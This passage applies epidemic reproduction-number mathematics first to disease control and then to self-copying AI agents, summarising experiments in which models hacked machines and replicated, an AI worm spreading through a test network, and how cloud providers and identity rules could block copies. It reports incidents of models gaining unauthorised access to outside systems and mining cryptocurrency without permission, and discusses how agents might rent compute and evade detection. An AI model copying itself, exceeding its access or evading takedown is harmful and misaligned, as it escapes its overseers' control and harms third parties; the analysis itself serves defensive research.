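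A state reproduction number counts entries into a stage of illness, which hosts enter by falling ill rather than by catching the infection. Suppose that an infected person causes 0.4 cases before symptoms, that 70% of infected people develop symptoms, and that those who do cause another 2 cases. R0 is 0.4 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.8. Each symptomatic case leads to 2 × 1/(1 − 0.4) × 0.7 = 2.33 new symptomatic cases, where 1/(1 − 0.4) accounts for onward infection before symptoms and 0.7 is the share who fall ill. To stop the spread, isolating people with symptoms must therefore prevent 57% of the infections they would otherwise cause. If infected people caused more than one case each before symptoms, isolating people with symptoms could not stop the spread.

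In reaction-diffusion models, populations move randomly through space while they reproduce. Wang's *Target reproduction numbers for reaction-diffusion population models* shows that a target reproduction number is the R0 of a modified model that counts only births in the target set. The modified model treats all other births as part of what happens between one counted birth and the next. In the matrix formula, the factor (I − B)⁻¹ accounts for these other births.

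These extensions allow more detailed descriptions of a population. They still assume that cases are few and that nothing outside the target changes.

### Infections that are already established

A disease agency usually starts control when an infection is already common, but T_S describes the spread of a few cases. The difference matters if past infection makes people easier to infect. *The minimum effort required to eradicate infections in models with backward bifurcation* (Safan, Heesterbeek and Dietz, 2006) studies a model in which recovered people are r times as susceptible as people who have never been infected. Infected people recover at rate α, and everyone dies at rate μ.

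Let x be the rate at which a never-infected person catches the infection. In a steady state, the transmission rate β must equal

(μ + x)(α + μ + rx)/(μ + rx).

When x is close to zero, this is α + μ, which corresponds to an R0 of 1. If r is above 1 + μ/α, the expression falls at first as x increases. A common infection can then persist at a transmission rate too low for a rare one to spread, because so many people are in the more susceptible group. Mathematicians call this a backward bifurcation. To eradicate an established infection, control has to reduce β below the expression's minimum, (√α + √(μ(r − 1)))²/r.

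Suppose that infection lasts about a year, life lasts about 50 years, and recovered people are twice as susceptible as they were before infection. The infection can persist until R0 falls to 0.64. If R0 is 1.5 before control, the usual rule gives a 33% cut in R0, but eradication requires 57%. After a 45% cut, R0 is 0.83, so a newly introduced infection would die out, but an established one would continue to infect about 36% of the population.

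Prevalence can also fall abruptly. If control tightens slowly in this example, prevalence falls to about 9% and then jumps to zero. *Backwards bifurcations and catastrophe in simple models of fatal diseases* describes such jumps, which can occur in either direction. If control later weakens and R0 rises above 1, the infection can return to a high level, and restoring the previous level of control may not remove it.

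Safan and colleagues replace R0 with another reproduction number, which is 1.5/0.64, or 2.35, in the example. The required effort is still one minus the inverse of this number. They show that it can be estimated from the steady state of an established infection. Safan and Dietz (2009), in *On the eradicability of infections with partially protective vaccination*, calculate the minimum effort for a vaccine given at birth that protects only partly. The 2006 result applies to a cut in all transmission. For control of one host type, a modeller would have to find the corresponding tipping point in a model with all the types.

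### Control that moves the infection elsewhere

The formulas also assume that untargeted entries of K stay the same. But mosquitoes that cannot reach people under bed nets may bite other hosts instead. This shift of blocked spread from the controlled type to other types is called displacement.

In the two-type example from the earlier sections, suppose that measures protect a fraction c of type-1 hosts and that a fraction d of the infections they prevent occur in type 2 instead. This adds 1.2cd to k21 and 0.8cd to k22. Setting the growth factor to 1 gives the required cut as

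c = 0.58/(1.08 − 0.8d).

| Share of blocked infections that move to type 2 | Cut needed in type 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| 25% | 66% |
| 50% | 85% |
| More than 62.5% | No cut is enough |

If a quarter of blocked infections moved and planners ignored this displacement, the planned 54% cut would leave cases growing by 11% per generation. If displacement exceeded 62.5%, complete protection of type 1 would raise k22 above 1 and make type 2 a reservoir. Planners cannot detect this from data collected before control starts. The existence condition has to hold for the matrix under control.

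A British trial of badger culling measured such an effect. Badgers can pass bovine tuberculosis to cattle, and researchers repeatedly culled them across randomly chosen areas of about 100 square kilometres. *Impacts of widespread badger culling on cattle tuberculosis* (Donnelly, Wei and colleagues, 2007) compared cattle there with cattle in similar areas without culling. Inside the culled areas, the incidence of tuberculosis in cattle was about 23% lower (95% interval 12–33%). On land up to two kilometres outside, it was about 25% higher, although the interval ran from 1% lower to 56% higher. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Positive and negative effects of widespread badger culling* (2006), also found a decrease inside and an increase outside.

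Changes in the badgers' behaviour probably explain the increase. Woodroffe, Donnelly and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of culling on badger Meles meles spatial organization*, found that badgers had larger home ranges in culled areas. On unculled land, home ranges were larger close to the boundary. Wider-ranging badgers can meet more cattle and more badgers from other groups. The drop in badger numbers lowered some entries of K, but the survivors' movements raised others.

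The size of the area affects the balance. A circular area of 100 square kilometres is surrounded by 83 square kilometres of land within two kilometres of its edge. If cattle and tuberculosis were equally common inside and outside, the average effects would almost cancel out, with about 20 extra cases outside for every 23 prevented inside. An area four times as large has less than twice as much adjoining land, so the extra cases would offset only about 40% of the benefit.

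Donnelly and colleagues estimate that the net effect was harmful between the first and second annual culls but beneficial after the fourth. After culling ended, the benefit inside the culled areas increased and the harm outside them disappeared. Localised culling, which the trial also tested, seemed to increase tuberculosis in cattle.

The trial measured disease in cattle, not the entries of K, so it cannot give a value for d or test a threshold. But because the areas were chosen at random, it is strong evidence that control in one place can increase disease in another. An agency that judged the programme only by results inside the culled areas would have overestimated its benefit.

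### Types that change under control

Badgers that extend their ranges across a boundary also make it harder to separate "inside" from "outside", which would be different host types in a model. T_S depends on the types staying the same and on hosts within each type behaving alike, and control can change that even if no animal moves.

Vaccination, for example, divides a type into protected and unprotected hosts. In the two-type example, protecting 60% of type 1 lowers T1 to 0.864 if unprotected hosts are spread evenly through the type. But unprotected hosts may cluster, as families who refuse a vaccine may. Suppose that 70% of the type-1 hosts whom an unprotected type-1 case would infect are also unprotected. The direct part of T1 is then 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 instead of 0.48. The part that passes through type 2 stays at 0.384, so T1 is 1.22 and the infection keeps spreading.

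The remedy is to make the clustered hosts a separate type and recalculate. This requires data on who mixes with whom after vaccination, which may not exist when the programme sets its target. If a pathogen evolves to infect vaccinated hosts, those hosts become a further type, and the old matrix cannot predict how they will transmit the new strain.

A type can also disappear. When farmers in the Anhui marshland gave up their cattle and buffalo, the 55% target for those animals no longer applied. An agency therefore has to re-estimate K as a programme proceeds.

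### How quickly an infection declines

A cut just above the threshold will eventually eliminate the infection, but may take a very long time. The next table shows how many generations 1,000 cases take to fall to one in the two-type example, starting from a settled mix of types and ignoring chance.

| Cut in type 1 | Growth factor | Generations until one case is left | Further cases in the meantime |
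|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.985 | 463 | About 66,000 |
| 60% | 0.928 | 93 | About 13,000 |
| 70% | 0.816 | 34 | About 4,400 |
| 80% | 0.706 | 20 | About 2,400 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 10 | About 1,000 |

If a generation takes two weeks, a 55% cut would take almost 18 years to bring the number of cases down to one, and a 60% cut would take less than four. Few programmes could keep their coverage constant for 18 years, and a small drop from 55% would bring coverage below the 53.7% threshold.

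The uncontrolled types limit how fast infection can decline. Even complete protection of type 1 leaves a growth factor of 0.5, the value of k22. In the study of sleeping sickness in Cameroon, the estimate for flies and animals without humans was 1.0. If the true value were slightly lower, control of humans alone could in theory eliminate the parasite, but it would take a great many generations.

Converting generations to days requires data on how long each type takes to infect others. *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* (2025) relates generations to days for groups with different timing. For a growth rate r per day, each column of the matrix is multiplied by the average of e^(−ra), where a is the time from when a host of that type is infected to when it infects another. The actual growth rate is the r that makes the largest eigenvalue of the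 new matrix equal to 1. Two populations with the same K can therefore decline at different speeds if their timing differs.

Cases can also rise at first even when the growth factor is below 1. In the mosquito example, cutting transmission to people by 80% lowers the growth factor to 0.89, but each infected traveller who arrives still infects 8 mosquitoes. Mari (2025) warns in *Sufficient reproduction numbers to prevent recurrent epidemics* that the usual targets may not prevent repeated flare-ups of this kind.

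A stricter target would require a case of any type to cause fewer than one new case in total. In the two-type example, a type-1 case causes 0.6 type-2 cases that protecting type 1 cannot prevent, so the 1.2 type-1 cases it causes must fall below 0.4. That requires a 67% cut, compared with 54% for eventual elimination. In the mosquito example, no amount of protection for people would meet the stricter target, because each infected person would still infect 8 mosquitoes.

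## Which machines a self-copying AI can spread through: experiments and incidents of 2025 and 2026

The matrix K can also describe how an AI agent copies itself from one machine to another. A machine counts as a case once a copy runs on it and can make further copies. The host types are classes of machine, called host classes, and k_ij is the average number of class-i machines that one infected class-j machine infects before someone removes the copy.

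This number depends on how often the copy tries to infect class-i machines, how often it succeeds and how long it survives. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 measured success rates for several classes. They provide much less evidence about attempts and survival, because the researchers told the agents to spread, chose the targets and generally did not interfere with the copies.

The classes differ mainly in hardware. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that lets the model run commands and use tools. Almost any computer can run a harness, but a capable model needs a lot of memory and usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) to run at a useful speed. The models that spread in these experiments were open-weight, which means that anyone can download their weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and run them without the developer's knowledge.

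In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute tested seven leading models on RepliBench, a set of tasks that cover the separate skills needed for self-copying. The best models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to set up copies on it and to keep access to it. The institute cautioned that a model could succeed at every task and still fail to copy itself, so the scores can't be converted into entries of K.

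### From one GPU machine to another

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. In each run, an agent on one machine had to break into another, copy a model and its harness there, and start the model. The target had a single, fairly simple weakness and no further defences. A run succeeded if the copied model answered requests.

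In the table, the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of weights. The third and fourth columns leave out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model that carried out the attack | Model it copied | Working copies | Success rate | Rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
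| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 | 81% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |

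Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so in these runs they installed a Qwen model instead. The highest figure, 81%, is therefore Claude Opus 4.6's success rate at installing Qwen, not at copying itself. Any further spread would depend on Qwen, which succeeded in 19% of runs. In epidemiological terms, Claude Opus 4.6 resembles a source outside the population that can start an outbreak by introducing cases, so its success rate does not belong in K.

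The rates do show how quickly an entry of K could change. The rate was 6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, and 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later in February 2026. Among the open-weight models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never produced a working copy, while its successor of the same size did so in 13% of runs. Biologists can usually treat transmission rates as stable for the length of a control programme, but an estimate for AI agents could be out of date within months.

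Breaking in was often easier than copying. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B took full control of the target in 64% of runs, more than three times as often as it produced a working copy. An earlier experiment that Air and colleagues cite gave an older Qwen model direct access to the target, so it did not have to break in, and 70% of its attempts to copy itself succeeded.

Copies could also copy themselves. A copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9% of runs against a second target, and the next copy succeeded in 6% of runs against a third. Each target had a different weakness, so the decline does not necessarily mean that copies lose ability.

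At a success rate of 9%, a copy has to make more than 11 attempts, on average, to replace itself. At 6% it needs about 17, and at 33%, the rate for Qwen3.6-27B, it needs three. Each run offered only one target, so the experiment cannot show how many attempts a copy would make.

In another demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread along a chain of four rented GPU machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. It made three copies in 2 hours 41 minutes, or about one every 54 minutes, and no one intervened after the start. If every attempt took 54 minutes and a third succeeded, a copy with a steady supply of equally weak targets would produce a new copy in under three hours on average. Defenders would therefore have to find copies very quickly to stop the spread by takedown alone.

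That supply is the main unknown. The researchers set up the vulnerable machines and directed each copy to the next machine. They also rented the machines, so the demonstration did not test whether an agent could rent one or pass a provider's identity checks.

These results therefore help estimate only one entry of K, from GPU machines to GPU machines. They measure the success rate of attempts, but not how often an agent would try to spread without instructions. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when given access to a computer cluster and put under operational pressure. Such a tendency would affect the number of attempts, and it could vary with the model, the situation and the class of machine.

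### A network where most machines have no GPU

To spread through an ordinary company, an agent would have to use machines that cannot run its model. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested this on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. These included servers, workstations and small connected devices, and ran various versions of Linux and Windows. The researchers designated five as GPU hosts, and the other 28 had no GPU.

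They then released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory. The researchers ran 15 trials, each starting with one copy and running for seven days without human help.

| Stage reached by the end of a trial | Average number of machines | Share of the 33 |
|---|---|---|
| The worm correctly identified a weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
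| It gained full control | 23.1 | 70% |
| A new copy ran on the machine | 20.4 | 62% |

The paper states that the worm gained control of 73.8% of the network, but this figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3. The chains of copies averaged 5.1 generations, and the longest reached seven.

A copy on a machine without a GPU sent its requests to a model on a GPU host and acted on the replies. It could find and attack further machines, but it needed that connection to decide how. If one GPU host became overloaded or unavailable, the copy could switch to another.

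Disabling every GPU host the worm uses would leave the remaining copies with no model to direct them, and they could not resume spreading unless they found another. Guan and colleagues write that disabling any subset of infected machines would not neutralise the worm, but this cannot be true of a subset that includes all those hosts. They also note that a future worm might use stolen access to commercial models or cloud computers, which would make it less dependent on infected GPU hosts.

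This dependence also complicates the use of the matrix K, which requires that the number of machines an infected machine infects depend only on its own class. For a machine without a GPU, that number also depends on whether a GPU host is available.

#### What the shared GPU pool leaves out

The main trials did not test whether the worm could maintain its own supply of GPU hosts. The researchers had 30 GPUs and wanted to run several networks in parallel, so a shared pool of GPUs ran the model for every copy. The pool represented GPU hosts that the worm had already taken over outside the company. It was available throughout, whether or not the worm reached any of the five GPU hosts in the network.

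The researchers tested the missing step separately, on machines with real GPUs. The worm installed the model and started a complete copy in 22 of 32 attempts, or 68.8%. With so few attempts, the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 82%.

Guan and colleagues argue that the pool did not inflate the number of machines the worm reached, because copies can fall back on GPU hosts infected earlier. They accept that the pool may have made the spread look faster. The argument holds only if at least one earlier GPU host survives. Defenders could stop a real worm by removing the early GPU hosts before it infected new GPU hosts, but no one in the trials could remove the pool.

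#### Estimating K from the trials

The totals cannot be turned directly into a reproduction number. Every case except the first has exactly one source, so the average number of new cases per infected machine over a finished outbreak is always just below 1, however fast the worm spreads. In an average trial, 21.4 machines, including the first, produced 20.4 new cases, or 0.95 each.

The number of generations gives a better rough guide. If each generation is 1.5 times as large as the one before, one copy leads to about 20 others in five generations. This factor would probably be higher in a large network of similar machines, because in the trials the worm was running out of uninfected machines, and the trials stopped after a week.

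It would also be an overall growth factor, like R0, and would not give the separate entries of K. The researchers provide a tree for each trial that records which machine infected which, so a reader could count the infections within and between the two classes. These counts would help show how easily copies reach each class, which is the information in the rows of K. They would be less useful for the columns, because copies on GPU hosts and on other machines had the same access to a model through the shared pool.

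The number of infected machines at first rose roughly in a straight line, whereas an infection normally speeds up as each new case becomes another source. The worm may have infected the easiest machines first, or something other than the number of copies, such as the capacity of the pool, may have limited the pace. Copies also shared the passwords they found and avoided attacking the same machine at once, so their successes were not independent. Any estimate of K from these trials would have to allow for these effects.

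#### Implications for hardening

Every machine in the network had at least one weakness, none had security software, and each could connect to all the others. A real company would have some machines without known weaknesses, might notice the attacks, and could divide its network so that each machine reaches only a few others, all of which would lower K. The worm also took about five days to reach half the network, which would give defenders time to respond.

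However, hardening could reduce infections by less than it reduces the success rate of a single attempt. The worm took full control in 44% of attempts, and its copies retried machines where earlier attempts had failed. If attempts were independent, five attempts per machine at 44% would take over 94% of machines. Halving the success rate to 22% would lower that share only to 71%, a cut of a quarter. In the control formulas, the efficacy of hardening is the reduction in infected machines, so researchers need to measure it over as many attempts as a real worm would make.

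Protection can also lapse, much as immunity to a disease can wane. An additional test used three machines with vulnerabilities published in April and May 2026, after the model was trained. Given the published information, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). A machine that was up to date in March could therefore be open to infection in May. Removing the worm from a machine doesn't protect that machine, because surviving copies can infect it again if the weakness remains.

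Most failed break-ins resulted from faulty attack code, which better models may write correctly. The worm got copies of itself running on 88% of the machines it controlled. Its harness included tools for copying, and the model dealt with any problems. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, however, copying was harder than breaking in for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The success rate for a class of machine therefore depends on the agent's software as well as on the machines and the model.

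### TV boxes and other household devices

Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, studied a class of machine with far less computing power. In several separate experiments at the AI company Anthropic, they tested whether small models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. None of the experiments showed a small model completing the whole process on such devices.

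In one experiment, a model with 9 billion weights succeeded in setting up a model on eight of the nine types of unfamiliar hardware tested. In another, the researchers ran a 26-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 4 on 15 Android TV boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 GB of memory, too little for one box to hold the whole model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*).

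*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, 100 words would take more than five minutes. Saxton also ran a 1-billion-weight model on a single home computer with 4 GB of memory and gave it control of three devices. The model generated a message that it had switched on a garage light, which was not on its list of devices and did not exist.

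If a model needs 15 boxes to run, the 15 together count as one case in K, and they have to take over 15 more to produce another. Losing one box could also disable the whole group until a replacement took over its part of the model. A matrix for household devices would therefore have to specify how many devices make up a host.

#### Slow growth and long survival

Zhou and Freeman estimate that the number of infected devices would take days to double. Huxiu's *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026), a Chinese article on the study, reports that the researchers estimate one setup would take 28 to 51 hours for a 9-billion-weight model and 71 to 150 hours for the 26-billion-weight one.

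K can be large even when growth is slow. Suppose that infections double every four days when no one removes them. Each infected host then infects another every 5.8 days on average. If owners clear their devices after an average of three days, each host infects about 0.5 others and the spread stops. If they take 60 days, each infects about 10, and hardening alone would have to prevent 90% of infections to stop the spread.

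Household devices may well stay infected for a long time because, as Huxiu notes, their owners may not check them for years. Huxiu also notes that Kimwolf, an earlier network of hijacked devices, infected more than 2 million. If infections started with one group of 15 boxes and doubled every four days, they would reach 2 million in about 68 days.

Even a network of 2 million boxes would have only about as much computing power as 40 H100s, a type of GPU common in data centres. It could still act as a reservoir, because that depends on whether infected devices infect enough others to replace themselves, and the network has no central point where it could be shut down.

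#### The end-to-end test

To test the whole sequence, the researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and put a worm on one of them. Among the open-weight models, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth.

The researchers treat the results as an upper bound because the devices required no login. Nolan quotes the software executive Gregory Kurtzer, who objects that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents were instructed to spread, and that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". These are good reasons not to use the success rate to estimate real spread. The test does show that a model can carry out the sequence when access is easy. Smaller models could not do so in the same setting.

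But GLM-5.2 would not fit on these devices. As Huxiu points out, the test did not show that it could run on ordinary TV boxes and spread from them. Devices that used a large model running elsewhere would depend on GPU hosts, like the machines without GPUs in the 33-machine network. To spread without GPU hosts, a household worm would need a small model with similar skill.

Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They estimated that rate from the scores of open-weight models with up to 30 billion weights on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. The scores rose almost linearly, by about 13.7 points a year.

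The forecast depends on whether general ability predicts skill at self-copying. Air and colleagues' results suggest that size, at least, predicts it poorly, since Qwen3.6-27B outperformed a model more than four times as large. That model could already copy itself between GPU machines in May. The forecast concerns the harder case of cheap, slow devices, and even a model with enough skill would need access to them.

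#### Copies that improve

When small models left notes for later copies, the success rate for setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as high as 84% in later ones. If nothing else changed, the corresponding entries of K would almost double, so an entry estimated at 0.6 from the first generation could rise to 1.1. Household devices could therefore become a reservoir soon after an early estimate indicated that they were not one.

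This problem would remain even with good data on attempts and survival. Researchers could estimate K from later generations only, but control would then start late. They could instead use the highest success rate seen in tests, which would make the required cut larger but safer.

The experiments with household devices provide evidence about only one entry of K, the one for spread from household devices to other household devices. They don't show how often a copy on a GPU machine would infect a household device, or how often a copy on a household device would infect a GPU machine. Those two entries determine whether household devices could reinfect GPU machines that defenders had cleared.

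### Breaches outside the laboratory

Real incidents involve machines that researchers did not prepare as targets. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet and found three such incidents. In each, a model reached the internet while in, or interacting with, a test environment run by the company Irregular, and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's live systems. Pixel Envy's *Fuck Everything, Says Anthropic, We Have Three Models Hacking Infrastructure* quotes the findings and notes that OpenAI had disclosed two models that exploited vulnerabilities autonomously.

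Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, but this is not a success rate, because the review counted runs in which a model could have reached the internet, whether or not it tried to break into anything. A breach by itself is also not a case, since an agent can control a machine from elsewhere without putting a copy on it.

Agents may also take computing power for other purposes. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes a December 2025 study by scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, in which an experimental agent left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Such incidents are evidence that agents sometimes use machines in ways their developers did not authorise. The experiments could not show this because their agents were told to spread.

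To estimate an entry of K from an incident, investigators would have to find out whether a copy ran on the machine, how long it lasted and which machines it infected next. They would also need to know which model each copy used and where that model ran. If the model ran on its developer's servers, the developer could stop the copy by cutting off access, but if the copy ran on its own weights, defenders would have to find the machine.

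## What cloud providers and GPU rental markets can do to keep copies out

A copy that runs on its own weights needs a GPU machine. In the 2026 experiments, agents got one by breaking in, but an agent with money could also rent one. Companies that rent out GPUs decide who gets a machine and for how long, so they can make it harder for copies to get in (hardening, a form of S-control) and remove them sooner (takedown, a form of I-control).

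If all rented machines form one host class, its row of K covers every way a copy can reach them. An agent can open an account and pay, take over another customer's account, or break into a machine that a customer is already running. Each hardening measure in the table affects only some of these routes.

| Measure | Effect on copies | Part of K that it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment checks | Agents open fewer accounts | The row, but only infections through new accounts |
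| Limits on new customers | Each new account gets fewer machines | The same |
| Account security | Agents take over fewer existing accounts | The row, but only infections through hijacked accounts |
| Abuse detection and suspension | Copies run for less time | The whole column |

Suppose each copy outside the cloud reaches one rented machine on average: 0.5 by paying, 0.2 through hijacked accounts and 0.3 by breaking in. Identity checks that stop 90% of an agent's rental applications lower the total only to 0.55.

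### Who can apply these measures

*How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) describes a $600 billion market dominated by Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. These companies can apply every measure in the table. New customers usually have to provide a payment card, and they can rent few or no high-end GPUs until they request a larger allowance. An established customer's account is therefore more useful to an agent than a new one. Providers can protect these accounts by requiring a second proof of identity at login and by searching public code for leaked access keys. When they find abuse, they can suspend an account and all its machines at once.

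Marketplaces such as Vast.ai let people and companies rent out their own GPUs. The marketplace runs the accounts and payments, so it can check identities, set limits and suspend customers. The owner can monitor the machine's network traffic and switch the machine off, but may not know who is renting it. Quick takedown therefore depends on the two cooperating, because the owner may notice suspicious traffic but the marketplace is better placed to link it to other machines the customer is renting. Owners also lose income when they disconnect a customer.

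On decentralised networks such as Akash, software matches customers with GPU owners, and customers can pay in cryptocurrency from a digital wallet. An agent can create new wallets in seconds without giving a name, so limits on new customers achieve little unless owners also ask for identification. If one owner ends a lease, the agent can rent from another with what is left in its wallet, and there may be no central operator that can suspend it everywhere. Exchanges that convert ordinary money into cryptocurrency often check identities, which could hinder an agent that earns dollars but not one that earns cryptocurrency.

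Such networks can supply suitable machines. Two of the four machines that Air and colleagues rented came from Spheron, a decentralised computing network.

An agent can apply to many providers. If each provider's check independently catches 95% of false identities, an agent that applies to 20 providers still has a 64% chance of getting at least one account. The efficacy of identity checks is therefore lower than the detection rate of a single check. Providers could reduce the difference by sharing details of rejected applications.

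### How well models rent computers and pass identity checks

RepliBench, the 2025 test of self-copying skills, included some of the steps these checks are meant to block, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the know-your-customer checks that financial services use to verify customers' identities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, and by summer 2025 two models had reached over 60%.

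These averages also cover other skills, such as obtaining a model's weights, so they don't measure how often models pass identity checks. The top models were strongest at obtaining computing power, the stage where providers check new customers, and weaker at keeping it, the stage where providers look for abuse.

Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, where the score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, a score of 50% means each attempt succeeds only 7% of the time. The single-attempt rate is more relevant if one failure locks an agent out, and the ten-attempt score if the agent can keep applying under new identities.

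The tasks were simplified versions of real ones, and the institute judged that models at the time were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The self-copying experiments of 2026 did not retest renting or identity checks, so the RepliBench results on these skills are more than a year old. Citing outside data, the institute estimates that open-weight models are four to eight months behind closed ones. If the same gap applies to these skills, open-weight models would have matched the summer 2025 scores by about spring 2026.

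### Finding copies and shutting them down

Air and colleagues list several signs that could reveal a copy, including large file transfers, unusual GPU use, newly started software for running models and scans of the network for other machines. But customers who rent GPUs for AI work routinely transfer and run large models. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B take up about 119 GB, and agents in the experiments moved them in several ways. Some downloaded them from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, as an ordinary customer might.

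Scans and attempted break-ins are better evidence, because few honest customers attack other people's machines. But a copy that spreads by renting doesn't need to do either. It could look like a small customer that pays its bills, and there would be no victim to complain. The provider would then have to look for links between accounts, such as shared payment sources or internet addresses. If the agent has hijacked an account instead, the real customer may notice the extra charges, but perhaps not until the next bill.

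Copies can spread faster than defenders usually respond. Air and colleagues report that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant in which companies took a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. Suppose a copy makes one attempt an hour and 9% succeed, the rate for copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B against a second target. It would produce about 22 more copies in 10 days. To keep that number below one, defenders would have to remove each copy within about 11 hours on average, a 95% cut in its lifetime.

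This calculation assumes the copy has an unlimited supply of machines as weak as those in the experiment. It also takes its detection time from companies looking for intruders, and cloud providers may be faster or slower at finding customers who misuse rented GPUs. To estimate this column of K, researchers would need providers' figures on how long abusive GPU accounts last before suspension.

The combined effect of hardening and takedown may also be smaller than their separate effects suggest. A convincing identity and a clean payment method help an agent pass the initial check and probably also help it escape suspension, so the copies that get through would be the hardest to find.

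### Customer identification rules

By spring 2026, the United States had considered but not adopted a general identity rule for cloud computing. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would require US providers to verify the identity of foreign customers before opening an account. It would apply to "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computing on which customers can run their own software. Providers would have to collect names, addresses, contact details, internet addresses and payment details, including any cryptocurrency wallet. They would also have to make sure their foreign resellers did the same.

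The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which proposed the rule, noted that other industries already have similar know-your-customer requirements. The rule could lower both a row and a column of K. Checks would stop some agents from opening accounts. Providers would also have to keep their records for at least two years after an account closed or was last used, and investigators who found one copy could use the records to trace others.

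However, the proposal has gaps as a defence against self-copying AI. Once a provider establishes that a customer and all its main owners are American, the rule stops applying to that account. Providers would have to use "reasonable due diligence" to check such claims, but a stolen American identity could still be an agent's best way to avoid the rule. The proposal also covers reporting large training runs, but this would not reveal a copy, because a copy runs a model that is already trained.

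Industry objected for other reasons. i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, argued that the definition of covered services lacked a coherent scope and that the compliance standards were insufficient. It also argued that the definition of a provider did not account for who has access to customer information. Read literally, for example, the definition could cover an American who rents out a single gaming PC through a marketplace, even if only the marketplace knows the customer. The association wanted the department to promote industry-vetted programmes for deterring abuse before imposing the rule.

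The consultation closed on 29 April 2024. *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, lists no later step. The proposal was based partly on a 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Newer US rules require some customer checks, but they aim to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they are not allowed to buy. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register makes certain chip exports to China conditional on "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures that prevent unauthorised remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect in November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other listed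 countries. Data centres must also find out who owns or controls their customers.

The November rule would miss most self-copying agents. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip performance used in export rules. That is about 750 H100 GPUs, whereas Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needs two. The rule also does not limit what data centres supply to customers from most other countries, so it would not cover an agent posing as a small European company.

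It may still lead providers to check more customers than the law requires. EconoTimes' *Bitdeer AI Cloud Restricts Access Under U.S. Export Rules* (2026) reports that one GPU provider blocked internet traffic from the listed countries and strengthened identity reviews for all customers. Chip makers can also apply pressure. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a report by The Information that Nvidia wants to know who a GPU cloud's customers are before it allocates chips to that cloud.

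Congress has considered the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026). These reports could help investigators find and take down an agent that uses several providers, although the bill's sponsors are concerned about China and other foreign adversaries.

China has a broader identity rule. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires users to give their real identities for services such as internet access, and Chinese cloud providers ask customers in mainland China to register under verified names.

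### Whether providers are an effective bottleneck

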